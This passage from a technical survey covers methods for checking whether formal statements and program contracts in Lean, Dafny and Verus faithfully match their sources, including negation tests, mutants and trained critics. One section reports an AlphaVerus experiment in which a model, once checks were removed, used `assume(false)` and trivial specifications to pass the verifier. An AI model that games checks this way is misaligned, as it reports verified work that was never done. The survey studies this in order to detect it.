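  intro h
  have := h (-1) (-1) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at this
```

The test also rejects the bare `False` theorem that one formalizer learned to write in training.

The test should negate the whole theorem, including "for all x and y". Xin and colleagues searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel and stopped when either search succeeded. However, the negation as they write it keeps the assumptions and negates only the conclusion. Here that would mean proving that x + y < 2 whenever xy = 1, which is also false, since x = y = 1 gives x + y = 2. At least 20% of their statements were incorrect even after filtering.

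*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied a negation test to statements that had passed a round trip in which several models all had to agree. The paper reports that the test removed 1.6% of all statements, but its chart shows the share remaining falling from 32.7% to 30.1%. These figures amount to 5–8% of the statements that had passed the round trip. Twelve olympiad medallists then rejected 28% of the rest. If the medallists found every remaining error, the negation test caught only about a sixth to a quarter of the errors in the statements it checked.

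A stronger prover would catch more errors, but even a perfect disproof test would miss unfaithful statements that aren't false. *Ground False* (2026) reports an audit of 367 ProofNet statements in which 104 were false and another 100, about half of the errors, were unfaithful but not false.

A disproof can also reveal a mistake in the source. *Lean-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) formalized a textbook exercise that allows any positive n and includes the exponent p^(n−2). Harmonic's Aristotle found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3. The textbook should have required n ≥ 2, and the Lean version copied the omission.

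Newer systems search for counterexamples more deliberately. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), one model proposes a counterexample and another proves in Lean that it works. The pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) starts looking for a counterexample when its proof search stalls. *AI4SLT* (2026) shows why this is useful, because three wrong statements in its library survived repeated review by an AI agent. The agent kept restructuring the failed proofs until a person found counterexamples.

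### Suspiciously easy statements

If a hard problem has a one-line proof in Lean, the formalizer may have lost the difficulty. *Sage* (2026) describes how this happens with yes/no questions. Suppose the source asks whether some integer n satisfies n³ = n + 24. A formalizer that doesn't know the answer may include both:

```
example : (∃ n : ℤ, n^3 = n + 24) ∨
    ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, n^3 = n + 24) := by
  exact Classical.em _
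```

The proof uses only the rule that every claim is either true or false. A judge may accept the back-translation as a neutral version of the question.

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tries six of Lean's automatic tactics in turn: `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` for up to 10 seconds each, then `aesop` for up to 30. Whether a tactic succeeds depends on how the formalizer wrote the statement as well as on the theorem. It also depends on the library, since `norm_num` can prove that √2 is irrational, a real theorem that Porto had to exempt.

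A statement that is easy to prove can still be correct. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates lemmas missing from Mathlib, and `aesop` alone proved between 4.1% and 10.8% of the statements, depending on the field. When Mei and Douglas looked for trivial proofs in two datasets, 13 of the 27 flags were false alarms. A one-line proof is more suspicious for an olympiad problem than for an arithmetic exercise, so the threshold for flagging a statement should depend on the difficulty of its source.

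A text search can find the emptiest statements without running any tactics. Lee and colleagues searched for eleven patterns, including `True` as a conclusion or assumption, and flagged between 0.6% and 4.6% of the declarations from five models. GPT-5 defined a mathematical concept as `True` 14 times. A back-translator that is given the theorem but not the definition will write the concept's usual name, so the English will look fine. But the patterns catch few of the errors. They flagged 1.9% of GPT-5's declarations, while a Claude judge rated only 45% of its files faithful.

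### Known hazards

Lean gives every subtraction and division a value. On natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and in Mathlib any real number divided by 0 is 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this statement in *FormalMATH*:

```
theorem example_5 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the first contains all of these except 1. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so the second set starts at 5 and the first set contains the second. The formula reads correctly in English, and it had passed back-translation, a negation test and expert review.

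Their static checkers, which inspect a statement without trying to prove it, check subtractions and divisions. For a subtraction a − b on natural numbers, they try to prove b ≤ a from the assumptions. For a division, they try to prove that the divisor isn't 0. They warn only if the proof fails. The automatic proofs succeed for about 60% of the expressions that are safe, which leaves many false alarms. On one benchmark, having a model review the warnings cut them from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed error.

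Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, the checkers produced 4,833 findings. Additional searches for counterexamples, contradictions and unproved axioms produced 398 of these, each with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong. The totals aren't error rates, because half of the 398 are axioms in a single benchmark and different versions of the same problem are counted separately. But the full *FormalMATH* dataset had 55 statements with counterexamples.

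Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running the static checkers first, then having a model compare each statement with its source, and leaving the final decision to people. They tested the second stage on 92 problems, asking the models about each of six types of error separately. The models found 80–91% of the errors, but only 20–30% of their flags were correct. Some incorrect flags probably fell on statements with a different type of error, so the models may be better at identifying faulty statements than these figures suggest. But a filter that discarded everything they flagged would still lose many good statements.

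### Concrete numbers

Evaluating a statement can expose errors that its notation hides. With Lean Workbook's faulty cube roots, where the exponent `1/3` equals 0, the inequality a + b + c ≥ 3∛(abc) for positive numbers becomes a + b + c ≥ 3, which fails when all three are 1/2:

```
example : ¬ ((1/2 : ℝ) + 1/2 + 1/2 ≥
    3 * (1/2 * (1/2) * (1/2)) ^ (1/3)) := by
  norm_num
```

The calculation has to follow Lean's rules. A Python script that evaluates `1/3` as 0.333 would repeat the misreading and pass the statement.

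Lean's Plausible library can search for such values automatically. *SeQLean* (2026) adapts it to database queries by generating many small random databases, looking for one on which two queries differ, and shrinking that database to a minimal example. Mei and Douglas instead translate Lean formulas into mpmath, a Python library for high-precision calculation, and compare both sides at sampled points.

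Their check flagged a claim that the other methods in their comparison accepted. For every function f that is smooth on the complex unit disk and nonzero at 0, the source claimed that some constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|^(m+1),

where k runs from 0 to m, for every m and every z in the disk. With f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which no constant C can satisfy as z approaches 0. The Lean translation was faithful, but the source was false.

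Sampling can miss a single point where the formal statement fails, and it can't show that the statement covers too small a domain. It also doesn't apply to much of algebra and topology.

### Results for the combined check

Mei and Douglas accept a statement only if it passes a direct judge, a round trip, the numerical check and the vacuity check. Each cell gives the share of accepted statements that are wrong, followed by the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

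| | Their own library | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Combined check | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as direct judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as direct judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

The combined check missed the fewest errors on all three datasets, but it also flagged up to 45% of the correct statements. Part of its lead on their own library comes from how the errors there were found, since their numerical and vacuity checks had originally caught 76 of the 289.

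On the other two datasets, the direct judge and the round trip together flagged 101 of the 102 labelled errors that the combined check caught in *Beyond Compilation*, and 183 of 186 in ProofNet. The numerical check was more useful for finding errors in the labels. It flagged 41 *Beyond Compilation* statements labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all 41.

Those labels came from GPT-5.2's scores, so the finding shows what a direct judge can miss. But 37 of the 41 statements had a defect in the source text, and only 8, about 3% of the 245 labelled correct, had a translation defect (some had both). All the checks together found translation defects in 18, or 7%, which is consistent with the 4% error rate (2–12%) in Zhang and colleagues' audit. A theorem translated from a false source is useless as a proving target, but if the translation is faithful, it can still be used to train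 a formalizer.

### An order of checks by cost

1. **Text patterns.** Reject files with no theorem, new axioms, or `True` in place of content. This costs almost nothing.
2. **Hazard scans and quick tactics.** Run the automatic tactics on the statement, on its negation, and with `False` as the conclusion. Porto's limits allow at most 80 seconds for each. Add a random search for small counterexamples where the types permit it.
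3. **Direct judge and round trip.** In Mei and Douglas's experiment, these cost about 4 and 7 cents per statement. The judge should also see the hazard warnings.
4. **Numerical evaluation.** This cost 20 cents and took 77 seconds per statement, because it also used model calls.
5. **Full proof searches for `False` and the negation.** On a sound statement, both searches use up their whole budget. A pipeline that will try to prove its statements anyway should wait and run them alongside the main proof search.
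6. **Human review.** This cost $6.89 per statement for *FormalMATH*.

A proof of `False` from the assumptions justifies rejecting the statement automatically, unless the goal in the source is to derive a contradiction. If the statement is disproved, someone should check the source before blaming the formalizer. A one-line proof or a hazard warning only justifies sending the statement for review.

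## Checking program specifications with tests and mutants

The checks in the previous section use only the formal statement. A developer can also check a program specification by running a program and seeing whether the specification accepts its output. A faithful specification accepts the output of a correct program and rejects the output of a faulty one.

### Two scores for a postcondition

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into two scores. In the project, nl2postcond, a model reads the English description of a Python function and writes a postcondition that Python can run. Each problem also has a trusted reference program and a set of test inputs.

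*Test-set correctness* records whether the reference program satisfies the postcondition on every test input. *Bug-completeness* is the share of faulty programs that the postcondition rejects. If M is the set of mutants, T the set of test inputs and c(i) the output of mutant c on input i, then

bug-completeness = |{c ∈ M : the postcondition is false for (i, c(i)) for some i ∈ T}| / |M|.

A postcondition that is always true passes the correctness test for every program and has a bug-completeness of 0.

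Standard mutation tools change one or two operators in a program. Endres and colleagues wanted more realistic mistakes, so they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and kept the ones that failed a test. They then asked it for 200 more, each with a deliberate error. After removing duplicates, they had a median of 55 mutants per problem.

The experiment used EvalPlus, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. Each model wrote ten postconditions per problem without seeing the reference program. An alternative "simple" prompt asked for a postcondition that captures only one aspect of the function.

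| Model and prompt | Correct postconditions | Problems with a correct one in ten | Mutants rejected, on average, by correct postconditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary prompt | 46% | 87% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| StarChat, ordinary prompt | 21% | 82% | 24% |

With GPT-4, the simple prompt raised correctness by 14 points and lowered bug-completeness by 33. A filter that only tests whether the reference program satisfies the postcondition would therefore favor the simple prompt, which produces weaker postconditions. The weakest common kind of postcondition states only the type of the return value. These type checks appeared in 47% of the postconditions that the team classified by hand and rejected 27% of the mutants on average, compared with 89% for equations between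 the output and the input.

Both scores depend on which tests and mutants are used. EvalPlus adds many tests to an earlier benchmark, HumanEval. With HumanEval's tests alone, about 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes within ten attempts would have been false. Deliberate errors were easier to catch than accidental ones. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 52% of all mutants but only 40% of those that GPT-3.5 had produced by accident.

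The postconditions were useful on real software too. In a collection of 525 historical Java bugs, they caught 64.

### The largest element

Suppose the request is "Return the largest element of a list", and the formalizer writes this contract:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
```

The postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The table shows the results of testing it on the outputs of a correct program and four mutants.

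| Program | Output for [1, 3, 5] | Output for [−7, −2] | Postcondition holds on both |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Correct program | 5 | −2 | yes |
| Returns the first element | 1 | −7 | no |
| Skips the last element | 3 | −7 | no |
| Starts its running maximum at 0 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Returns the maximum plus one | 6 | −1 | yes |

The postcondition is test-set correct, but its bug-completeness is only 50%. The two surviving mutants return numbers that aren't in the list. One more line rejects them both:

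```
  ensures m in a
```

The mutant that starts at 0 contains a common beginner's mistake, and it gives a wrong answer only when every number in the list is negative. If the tests included no such list, the program would look correct and would not count as a mutant.

A literal back-translation of the original contract is "Given a nonempty list of integers, the method returns an integer that is greater than or equal to every element of the list." A careful judge can notice that this doesn't require the result to be in the list. But the omission is easy to miss, because many people would explain "largest" as "greater than or equal to every element". A back-translator might also shorten the sentence to "returns the maximum", and then no judge could find the error from the English.

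### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a judge misses this kind of omission. The method checks a program's code, its contract and its docstring (the English description of a function) against each other, with one check for each of the six directed pairs. In one check, Dafny verifies that the code satisfies the contract. In the other five, GPT-4 regenerates one item from another, and the method compares the new version with the original. It compares contracts by using Dafny to prove them equivalent, programs by running them on five test inputs, and docstrings by asking GPT-4. Clover accepts a program only if all six checks pass.

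The team wrote 60 textbook programs and four incorrect versions of each, all of which still pass Dafny's verifier. With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%). With up to ten attempts, where one success is enough, it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the 240 incorrect versions in either case.

The next table shows how each check did with ten attempts. The first column of numbers shows how many correct programs were accepted, and the others show how many incorrect versions were rejected, all out of 60.

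| Check | Correct programs accepted | Contract weakened | Docstring changed | Contract and docstring weakened | Contract and code changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code satisfies contract | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract to code | 57 | 16 | 3 | 21 | 27 |
| Contract to docstring | 60 | 13 | 34 | 4 | 27 |
| Docstring to contract | 53 | 60 | 54 | 30 | 60 |
| Code to docstring | 60 | 0 | 54 | 43 | 40 |
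| Docstring to code | 56 | 4 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| All six | 52 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The contract-to-docstring check, which is a round-trip check, missed 47 of the 60 weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as the two texts didn't contradict each other. The setup was also lenient, because GPT-4 wrote three docstrings per attempt and only one had to match, so a faulty contract had up to 30 chances to pass. Amster and colleagues' Dafny results on the same benchmark show that newer models with a better prompt do much better.

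Regenerating the code from the contract missed 44 of the weakened contracts. Silent repair probably explains many of these misses. If a contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, a model will write the usual program for the maximum, and its outputs will match the original's.

Generating a second contract from the docstring caught all 60 weakened contracts, because the docstring still contained the missing condition and Dafny compares contracts exactly. The legal pipeline described earlier instead formalized the back-translation, which had already lost the condition. The docstring-to-contract check also rejected seven correct programs, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, which should be less of a problem with current models. However, people had weakened the 60 contracts by hand, so GPT-4 had no particular tendency to make the same omissions. If one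 model writes both contracts in a real pipeline, it may leave out the same condition twice.

The perfect rejection record comes from small programs. Even with no errors in 60 examples of one type, the true error rate for that type could be as high as about 5%. Clover also requires a docstring that determines a single output for every input. That requirement and the lack of support for helper functions ruled out 17 of the 50 programs in an outside dataset, MBPP-DFY-50. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were wrong, even though people had translated the dataset by hand. Five had a docstring that contradicted the precondition, and one had a trivial postcondition.

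Clover also worked as a filter for repeated attempts. GPT-4 wrote code and a contract from the docstring alone, up to 20 times per program. It produced a correct answer for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and accepted no incorrect answers. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) uses a similar check in a chatbot that hides the Dafny from its user. A model must be able to rebuild an equivalent program from the chatbot's English description.

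### Proving that a contract is weak

Tests can show that a mutant satisfies a contract on the tested inputs, but not on all inputs. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) use the verifier to check whether it does so on all inputs. They call a contract *weak* if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input.

To show that a contract is weak, their tool mutates the program and keeps the mutants that Dafny can verify against the unchanged contract. It then searches for an input on which a mutant and the original return different results. The mutant and the input form a certificate that anyone can recheck. In the largest-element example, a program that returns the maximum plus one would be such a mutant, with [1, 3, 5] as the input.

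To show that a contract is strong, the tool calls the method twice on the same input and tries to prove that the results are equal. For the example, a simplified version is:

```
method SameAnswer(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  var x := Largest(a);
  var y := Largest(a);
  assert x == y;
}
```

Dafny uses only a method's contract when it reasons about a call, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract determines the result. The assertion fails for the original contract but holds once the contract also ensures `m in a`, because each result is then in the list and at least as large as the other.

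Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and 3,323 of the contracts (85%) were weak. In one benchmark, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong in single-method files were weak. One of these contracts is for a method that counts the rungs to add to a ladder. Its postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 satisfies it. In the other benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, the certificates contradicted 20 of 218 labels, and 19 of those 20 had marked a weak contract as strong.

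The certificates don't use the English request, so they can't show whether a contract is faithful to it. If the request is to return any position where a number occurs, a faithful contract has to allow several answers, which makes it weak. The earlier contract that required removing the last element of an array instead of the first is strong, because it allows exactly one output, but it is unfaithful.

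Weak specifications also occur in carefully verified systems. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When the study's researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the program still passed verification.

### Preconditions that exclude too much

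Most of these checks focus on postconditions, but a precondition can also make a contract unfaithful. Suppose the request for the largest element adds "or −1 if the list is empty". The contract above requires a nonempty list, so a program could return 99 for an empty list without violating the contract.

Mutants can miss a precondition that wrongly excludes the empty list. DafnyCert compares programs only on inputs that satisfy the precondition, so it would never try the empty list. The round trip can also miss the error, because "given a nonempty list" looks like a harmless assumption. To catch it, the tests need to include an empty list and check that the precondition accepts it.

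*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests the precondition and the postcondition separately. Models write specifications in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The precondition must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and the postcondition must do the same for correct and wrong outputs. In an example about searching a sorted list, one precondition wrongly excludes lists with repeated numbers because it requires every number to be larger than the one before it.

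Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to break other people's programs. If a program gives the wrong answer on a hack, that answer becomes a test for the postcondition, so the contestants' faulty programs serve as natural mutants. Verus specifications don't normally run as programs, so the team extended a Verus feature that turns them into executable Rust. They also converted the test files with a round trip, in which one program turned each file into Rust values and another turned the values back into text that had to match the original byte for byte.

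| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Testing only on valid inputs and correct outputs would have overstated GPT-5.3 Codex's score by about 19 points. The model's mistakes often had little to do with the difficulty of the programming problem. Of 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python.

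Agarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but failed a test, it called 49 (25.7%) correct, so its specificity on these natural errors was about 74%. The experiment didn't include a round trip, and a blind back-translator might have caught some of the 49 that the model missed when judging its own work. Still, unlike a judge's opinion, a failed test provides a specific input or output that the specification handles wrongly.

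### What tests and round trips can detect

Checking a specification with tests and mutants requires a trusted program, or at least trusted outputs, and a specification that a computer can evaluate, while the round trip requires only the English description and the contract.

| Fault | Tests and mutants | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | found if a mutant exploits the gap | found if the judge notices the missing condition |
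| Postcondition too strong | found if a correct output violates it | found if the judge notices the extra condition |
| Contract and reference program share a mistake | missed | found if the back-translation describes the mistake |
| Precondition too strong | found only if the tests require it to accept the excluded inputs | found only if the judge objects to the extra assumption |
| Request has two readings | the reference program settles which one applies | either reading may pass |

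The case in the third row is the main reason to keep a round trip even when a program is available. In the array example, the code removed the last element and the contract specified the same behavior. If that code were the reference program, the contract would pass every test and could reject every mutant, but the round trip would still show that the method removes the wrong element.

The last row is a reason to keep the tests. Endres and colleagues describe a function that should remove duplicated numbers from a list. The programmer wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4], but the docstring could also mean that one 2 should stay. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. An accurate back-translation of either could match the docstring, but a single test shows which reading the programmer meant.

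No published study appears to have run tests, mutants and a modern round trip on the same machine-written contracts. Clover comes closest, but it used GPT-4, and its errors were planted. Liu and colleagues combine generated tests with a round trip in Monty.

### Weak contracts in benchmarks and training sets

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for which models must write verified programs. Models translated many of the specifications from other languages or from English, and a model judge compared the translations with their sources. The team then read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source, at most about 125 in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications in this sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample included only tasks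 that a model had solved, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so the share of weak ones in the whole benchmark may be lower.

A model trained on such tasks gets full reward for a program that meets its task's weak specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* calls this a "correct but misaligned reward". Its pipeline used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter the benchmark's Dafny tasks before training. Claude scored each contract from 0 to 3 for faithfulness and separately for how much it gave away about the implementation. This filter relies on direct judgment, so it may miss some errors that tests would catch.

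The problem is worse when the model writes the contracts as well. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Verus. Successful translations became examples in later prompts, so one bad translation could influence many others. To prevent this, the pipeline rejects a translation in any of three cases:

- It contains a known way around the verifier, such as `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept any program.
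- A model judges that its specification or algorithm doesn't match the Dafny original.
- An "exploit model" finds a trivial program that meets the specification. It makes 32 attempts, with programs such as one that returns an empty array.

The exploit model would catch the incomplete sorting contract from the first section. Whether it catches the largest-element contract depends on the language. An ordinary integer in Rust has a maximum value, so a trivial program can satisfy the contract by always returning that value. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so no constant satisfies the contract and the program has to examine the list. A mutant of the correct program reveals the gap in either language.

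An exploit model can also reject faithful specifications. For example, if the request is to return any element of a nonempty list, returning the first one is trivial but correct.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 programs without the three checks. At first the model used `assume(false)` in a single translation, but it soon used it in all of them. When the team blocked that statement, the model found other ways to pass, including trivial specifications and a setting that permits infinite loops. The behavior spread through the outputs chosen for reuse as examples, without any change to the model's weights. The experiment removed all three checks together, so it doesn't show how much the exploit model contributes. The full pipeline produced 247 translated programs, along with 579 examples that each pair a specification with a trivial program that exploits it.

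*SpecRL* builds wrong outputs into the reward itself. It runs an existing Dafny program on various inputs, has a model propose plausible wrong outputs, and rewards a verified contract by the share of them that it rejects. The paper also uses the largest-element example, with a program that returns −1 for an empty list:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Rejected without the membership condition | Rejected with it |
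|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | no | no |

Adding the membership condition raises the reward from 0.25 to 0.75. The method can also detect a precondition that excludes too much, as the last row shows. A contract counts as accepting any output for an input it excludes, so a contract that requires a nonempty list can't reject 99 as the output for the empty list. It earns full reward only if it also covers the empty list.

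On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way rejected 26% more wrong outputs, in relative terms, than one trained only on examples. But the reward scores contracts against the existing program, so if the program has a bug, the best-scoring contract describes the buggy behavior.

Some training sets are filtered with such tests and others aren't. For *Re:Form*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote contracts for 20,000 Dafny functions and the Dafny verifier checked them, but it doesn't detect weak contracts. *ATLAS* (2025) adds soundness and completeness checks. Its base model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, solved 15.8% of a benchmark's tasks within five attempts. Training without these checks raised that to 58.4%, and training with them raised it further. The benchmark counts a task as solved if the program verifies and its contract isn't trivial, so the result doesn't show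 that the checks made contracts more faithful.

### Using the methods together

A developer with a trusted program should run the tests first, because they take little compute and their failures are easy to interpret. The inputs should come from the English request, not from the contract, or they may leave out the same cases as the contract. If the request is to find the largest element of a list, useful inputs include an empty list, a single number, a tie and a list of negative numbers. Each test should check that the precondition accepts the valid input before evaluating the postcondition. Otherwise, a contract can pass a test by excluding its input.

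When no trusted program is available, a model can write the expected outputs from the English description. Those outputs may be wrong, so a contract that fails a test should be reviewed rather than rejected automatically.

Surviving mutants can also make the judge's task easier by letting it answer a specific question instead of comparing two similar sentences. For example, the judge could be asked, "The request is to return the largest element. May the method return 6 for [1, 3, 5]?" Even a model that overlooks the missing membership condition when comparing sentences should find this easy. The judge can also answer yes when the request permits the mutant's output, which separates a weak contract from one that rightly allows several answers. In Monty, the programmer answers a similar question when two candidate assertions remain, about a case where the assertions give different results.

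Contracts that pass the tests should still go through the round trip, with the precondition and postcondition translated and compared separately. The judge should be prompted to look for inputs that the request allows but the precondition excludes, since neither the tests nor a general comparison can be relied on to find them.

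## Trained classifiers that score text against formula

The direct judges in earlier sections were mostly general models following a prompt. A developer can instead train a model specifically to read the source text and the formal statement together and output a score or a verdict, with no back-translation. Such a model can be small enough to run on every candidate, and training can make it stricter. But it learns whatever separates right pairs from wrong ones in its training data, which may not be whether the text and the statement have the same meaning.

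### FormalAlign

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *FormalAlign*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on pairs of English and Lean drawn from Mathlib. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the usual loss for a formalizer. If x is the source text and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of its formal statement, it is

L₁ = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x).

The second loss is *contrastive*, meaning that it rewards the model for telling matched pairs from mismatched ones. Let uᵢ be the model's internal representation at the end of text i, and vₖ its representation at the end of formal statement k. For a batch of N pairs,

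L₂ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/t) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/t) ],

where cos is cosine similarity and t is a scaling constant. The loss falls as each text moves closer to its own formal statement than to the others in the batch. The mismatches in training are therefore statements of different theorems. A model can learn to separate a theorem about cones from one about primes without ever noticing a wrong constant.

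To score a new pair, FormalAlign averages two numbers:

score = ½ [ exp((1/n) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)) + cos(u, v) ].

The first term, certainty, measures how likely the formal statement is under the model, given the text. Lu and colleagues accept a pair if the score is above 0.7.

Certainty has the same weakness as embedding similarity. If the model gives each token of a 60-token statement a probability of 0.9, certainty is 0.90. Changing one constant to a wrong one with a probability of 0.01 lowers certainty only to 0.83, if the other probabilities stay the same. A faithful statement of the same length with ten unusual but correct tokens at 0.3 each, and the rest at 0.9, gets 0.75, so it scores below the wrong statement. A mistake that formalizers often make may lower certainty even less, because a model trained as a formalizer can give it a high probability.

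The test sets paired each text with one correct statement and 21 wrong ones. Lu and colleagues made the wrong ones by changing a constant, an exponent or a variable's type, swapping = and ≠, adding a variable, or substituting an unrelated theorem. On miniF2F's validation problems, FormalAlign gave the correct statement the highest score 66.4% of the time. The rate was 53.7% using certainty alone and 20.5% using similarity alone. Training without the contrastive loss lowered it from 66.4% to 52.5%.

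Lu and colleagues also compared FormalAlign with Lean experts on 80 miniF2F pairs, divided between matches and mismatches. The experts were right 79.58% of the time on average, FormalAlign 65.00% and GPT-4o 47.50%. Each expert took about three hours, while FormalAlign took less than two minutes.

The GPT-4o figure is hard to believe because the team chose the score threshold that gave GPT-4o its best result, and either accepting everything or rejecting everything would already be right at least half the time. FormalAlign's figure is also lower than its other results suggest. On the full miniF2F test set, its precision of 66.7% and recall of 63.4% correspond to a specificity of about 98%, which would give 81% accuracy on a balanced sample. The difference may be because the 80 pairs contained more of the subtle errors and fewer unrelated theorems.

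General models have since overtaken FormalAlign. On a later benchmark of mostly natural errors, described next, GPT-4o scored 67.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.2%.

### CriticLean and FineLeanCorpus

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The core training data is 4,000 pairs, half correct and half incorrect, with feedback from human experts that Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded into longer explanations. For supervised training, the team added correct pairs from *FormalMATH*, Lean code that doesn't compile, and errors that Gemini planted in correct statements. They also mixed in three times as much general mathematics and code. They used only the 4,000 core pairs for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the human label and was in the required format.

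Their benchmark, CriticLeanBench, has 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs. The last column below is calculated for a formalizer that is right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Errors among accepted statements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 75.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B, after reinforcement learning | 87.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 14% |
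| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 95.6% | 40.0% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 89.6% | 32.0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised training | 69.8% | 94.4% | 45.2% | 37% |

Training mostly made Qwen3-32B stricter. Its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, or seven pairs, but its specificity rose by ten points and its recall fell by eight. The trained model is still useful for building a dataset because it leaves about as few errors in it as Gemini does. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more accuracy but remained a poor filter.

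All the specificities are somewhat inflated, because 50 of the 250 incorrect pairs don't compile and a pipeline would remove them before they reached the critic. If the trained Qwen3-32B rejected all 50, its specificity on the other 200 was 82%.

Peng and colleagues used their critics to build FineLeanCorpus, which had 285,957 statements at publication. Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote a statement for each problem and tried again whenever the compiler or the critic rejected it. A stronger critic then filtered the statements that passed. In a sample of 500 problems, 63 passed on the first attempt and 264 within 200 attempts, so three quarters of the accepted statements came from retries.

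Human reviewers found accuracy from 69% to 100%, depending on the source of the problems. Weighting each source by its size gives an accuracy of about 77% for the whole corpus. The paper estimates that the final filter removed 74.7% of the remaining errors. If both figures are right, about half of the statements that passed the first critic were wrong. That fits the earlier calculations on retrying, in which errors accumulate on hard problems.

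To show how strict their standard was, the same reviewers also checked 50 entries from Lean Workbook, which was filtered with a round trip, and found 84% correct. The largest part of FineLeanCorpus was 73% correct. Both sets come from the Art of Problem Solving forum, so the two figures allow a rough comparison of the checks. But Lean Workbook covers only the topics that are easier to formalize, and its pipeline didn't retry up to 200 times as FineLeanCorpus's did, so the difference doesn't show that the round trip is the better check.

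Using the critic worked better than checking compilation alone. In a separate human check on 50 problems, Kimina's statements were correct 38% of the time with one attempt, 54% when it retried until the code compiled, and 84% when it retried until the critic also accepted. The last figure probably covers only problems for which some statement passed both checks.

### Prompted scorers in 2026

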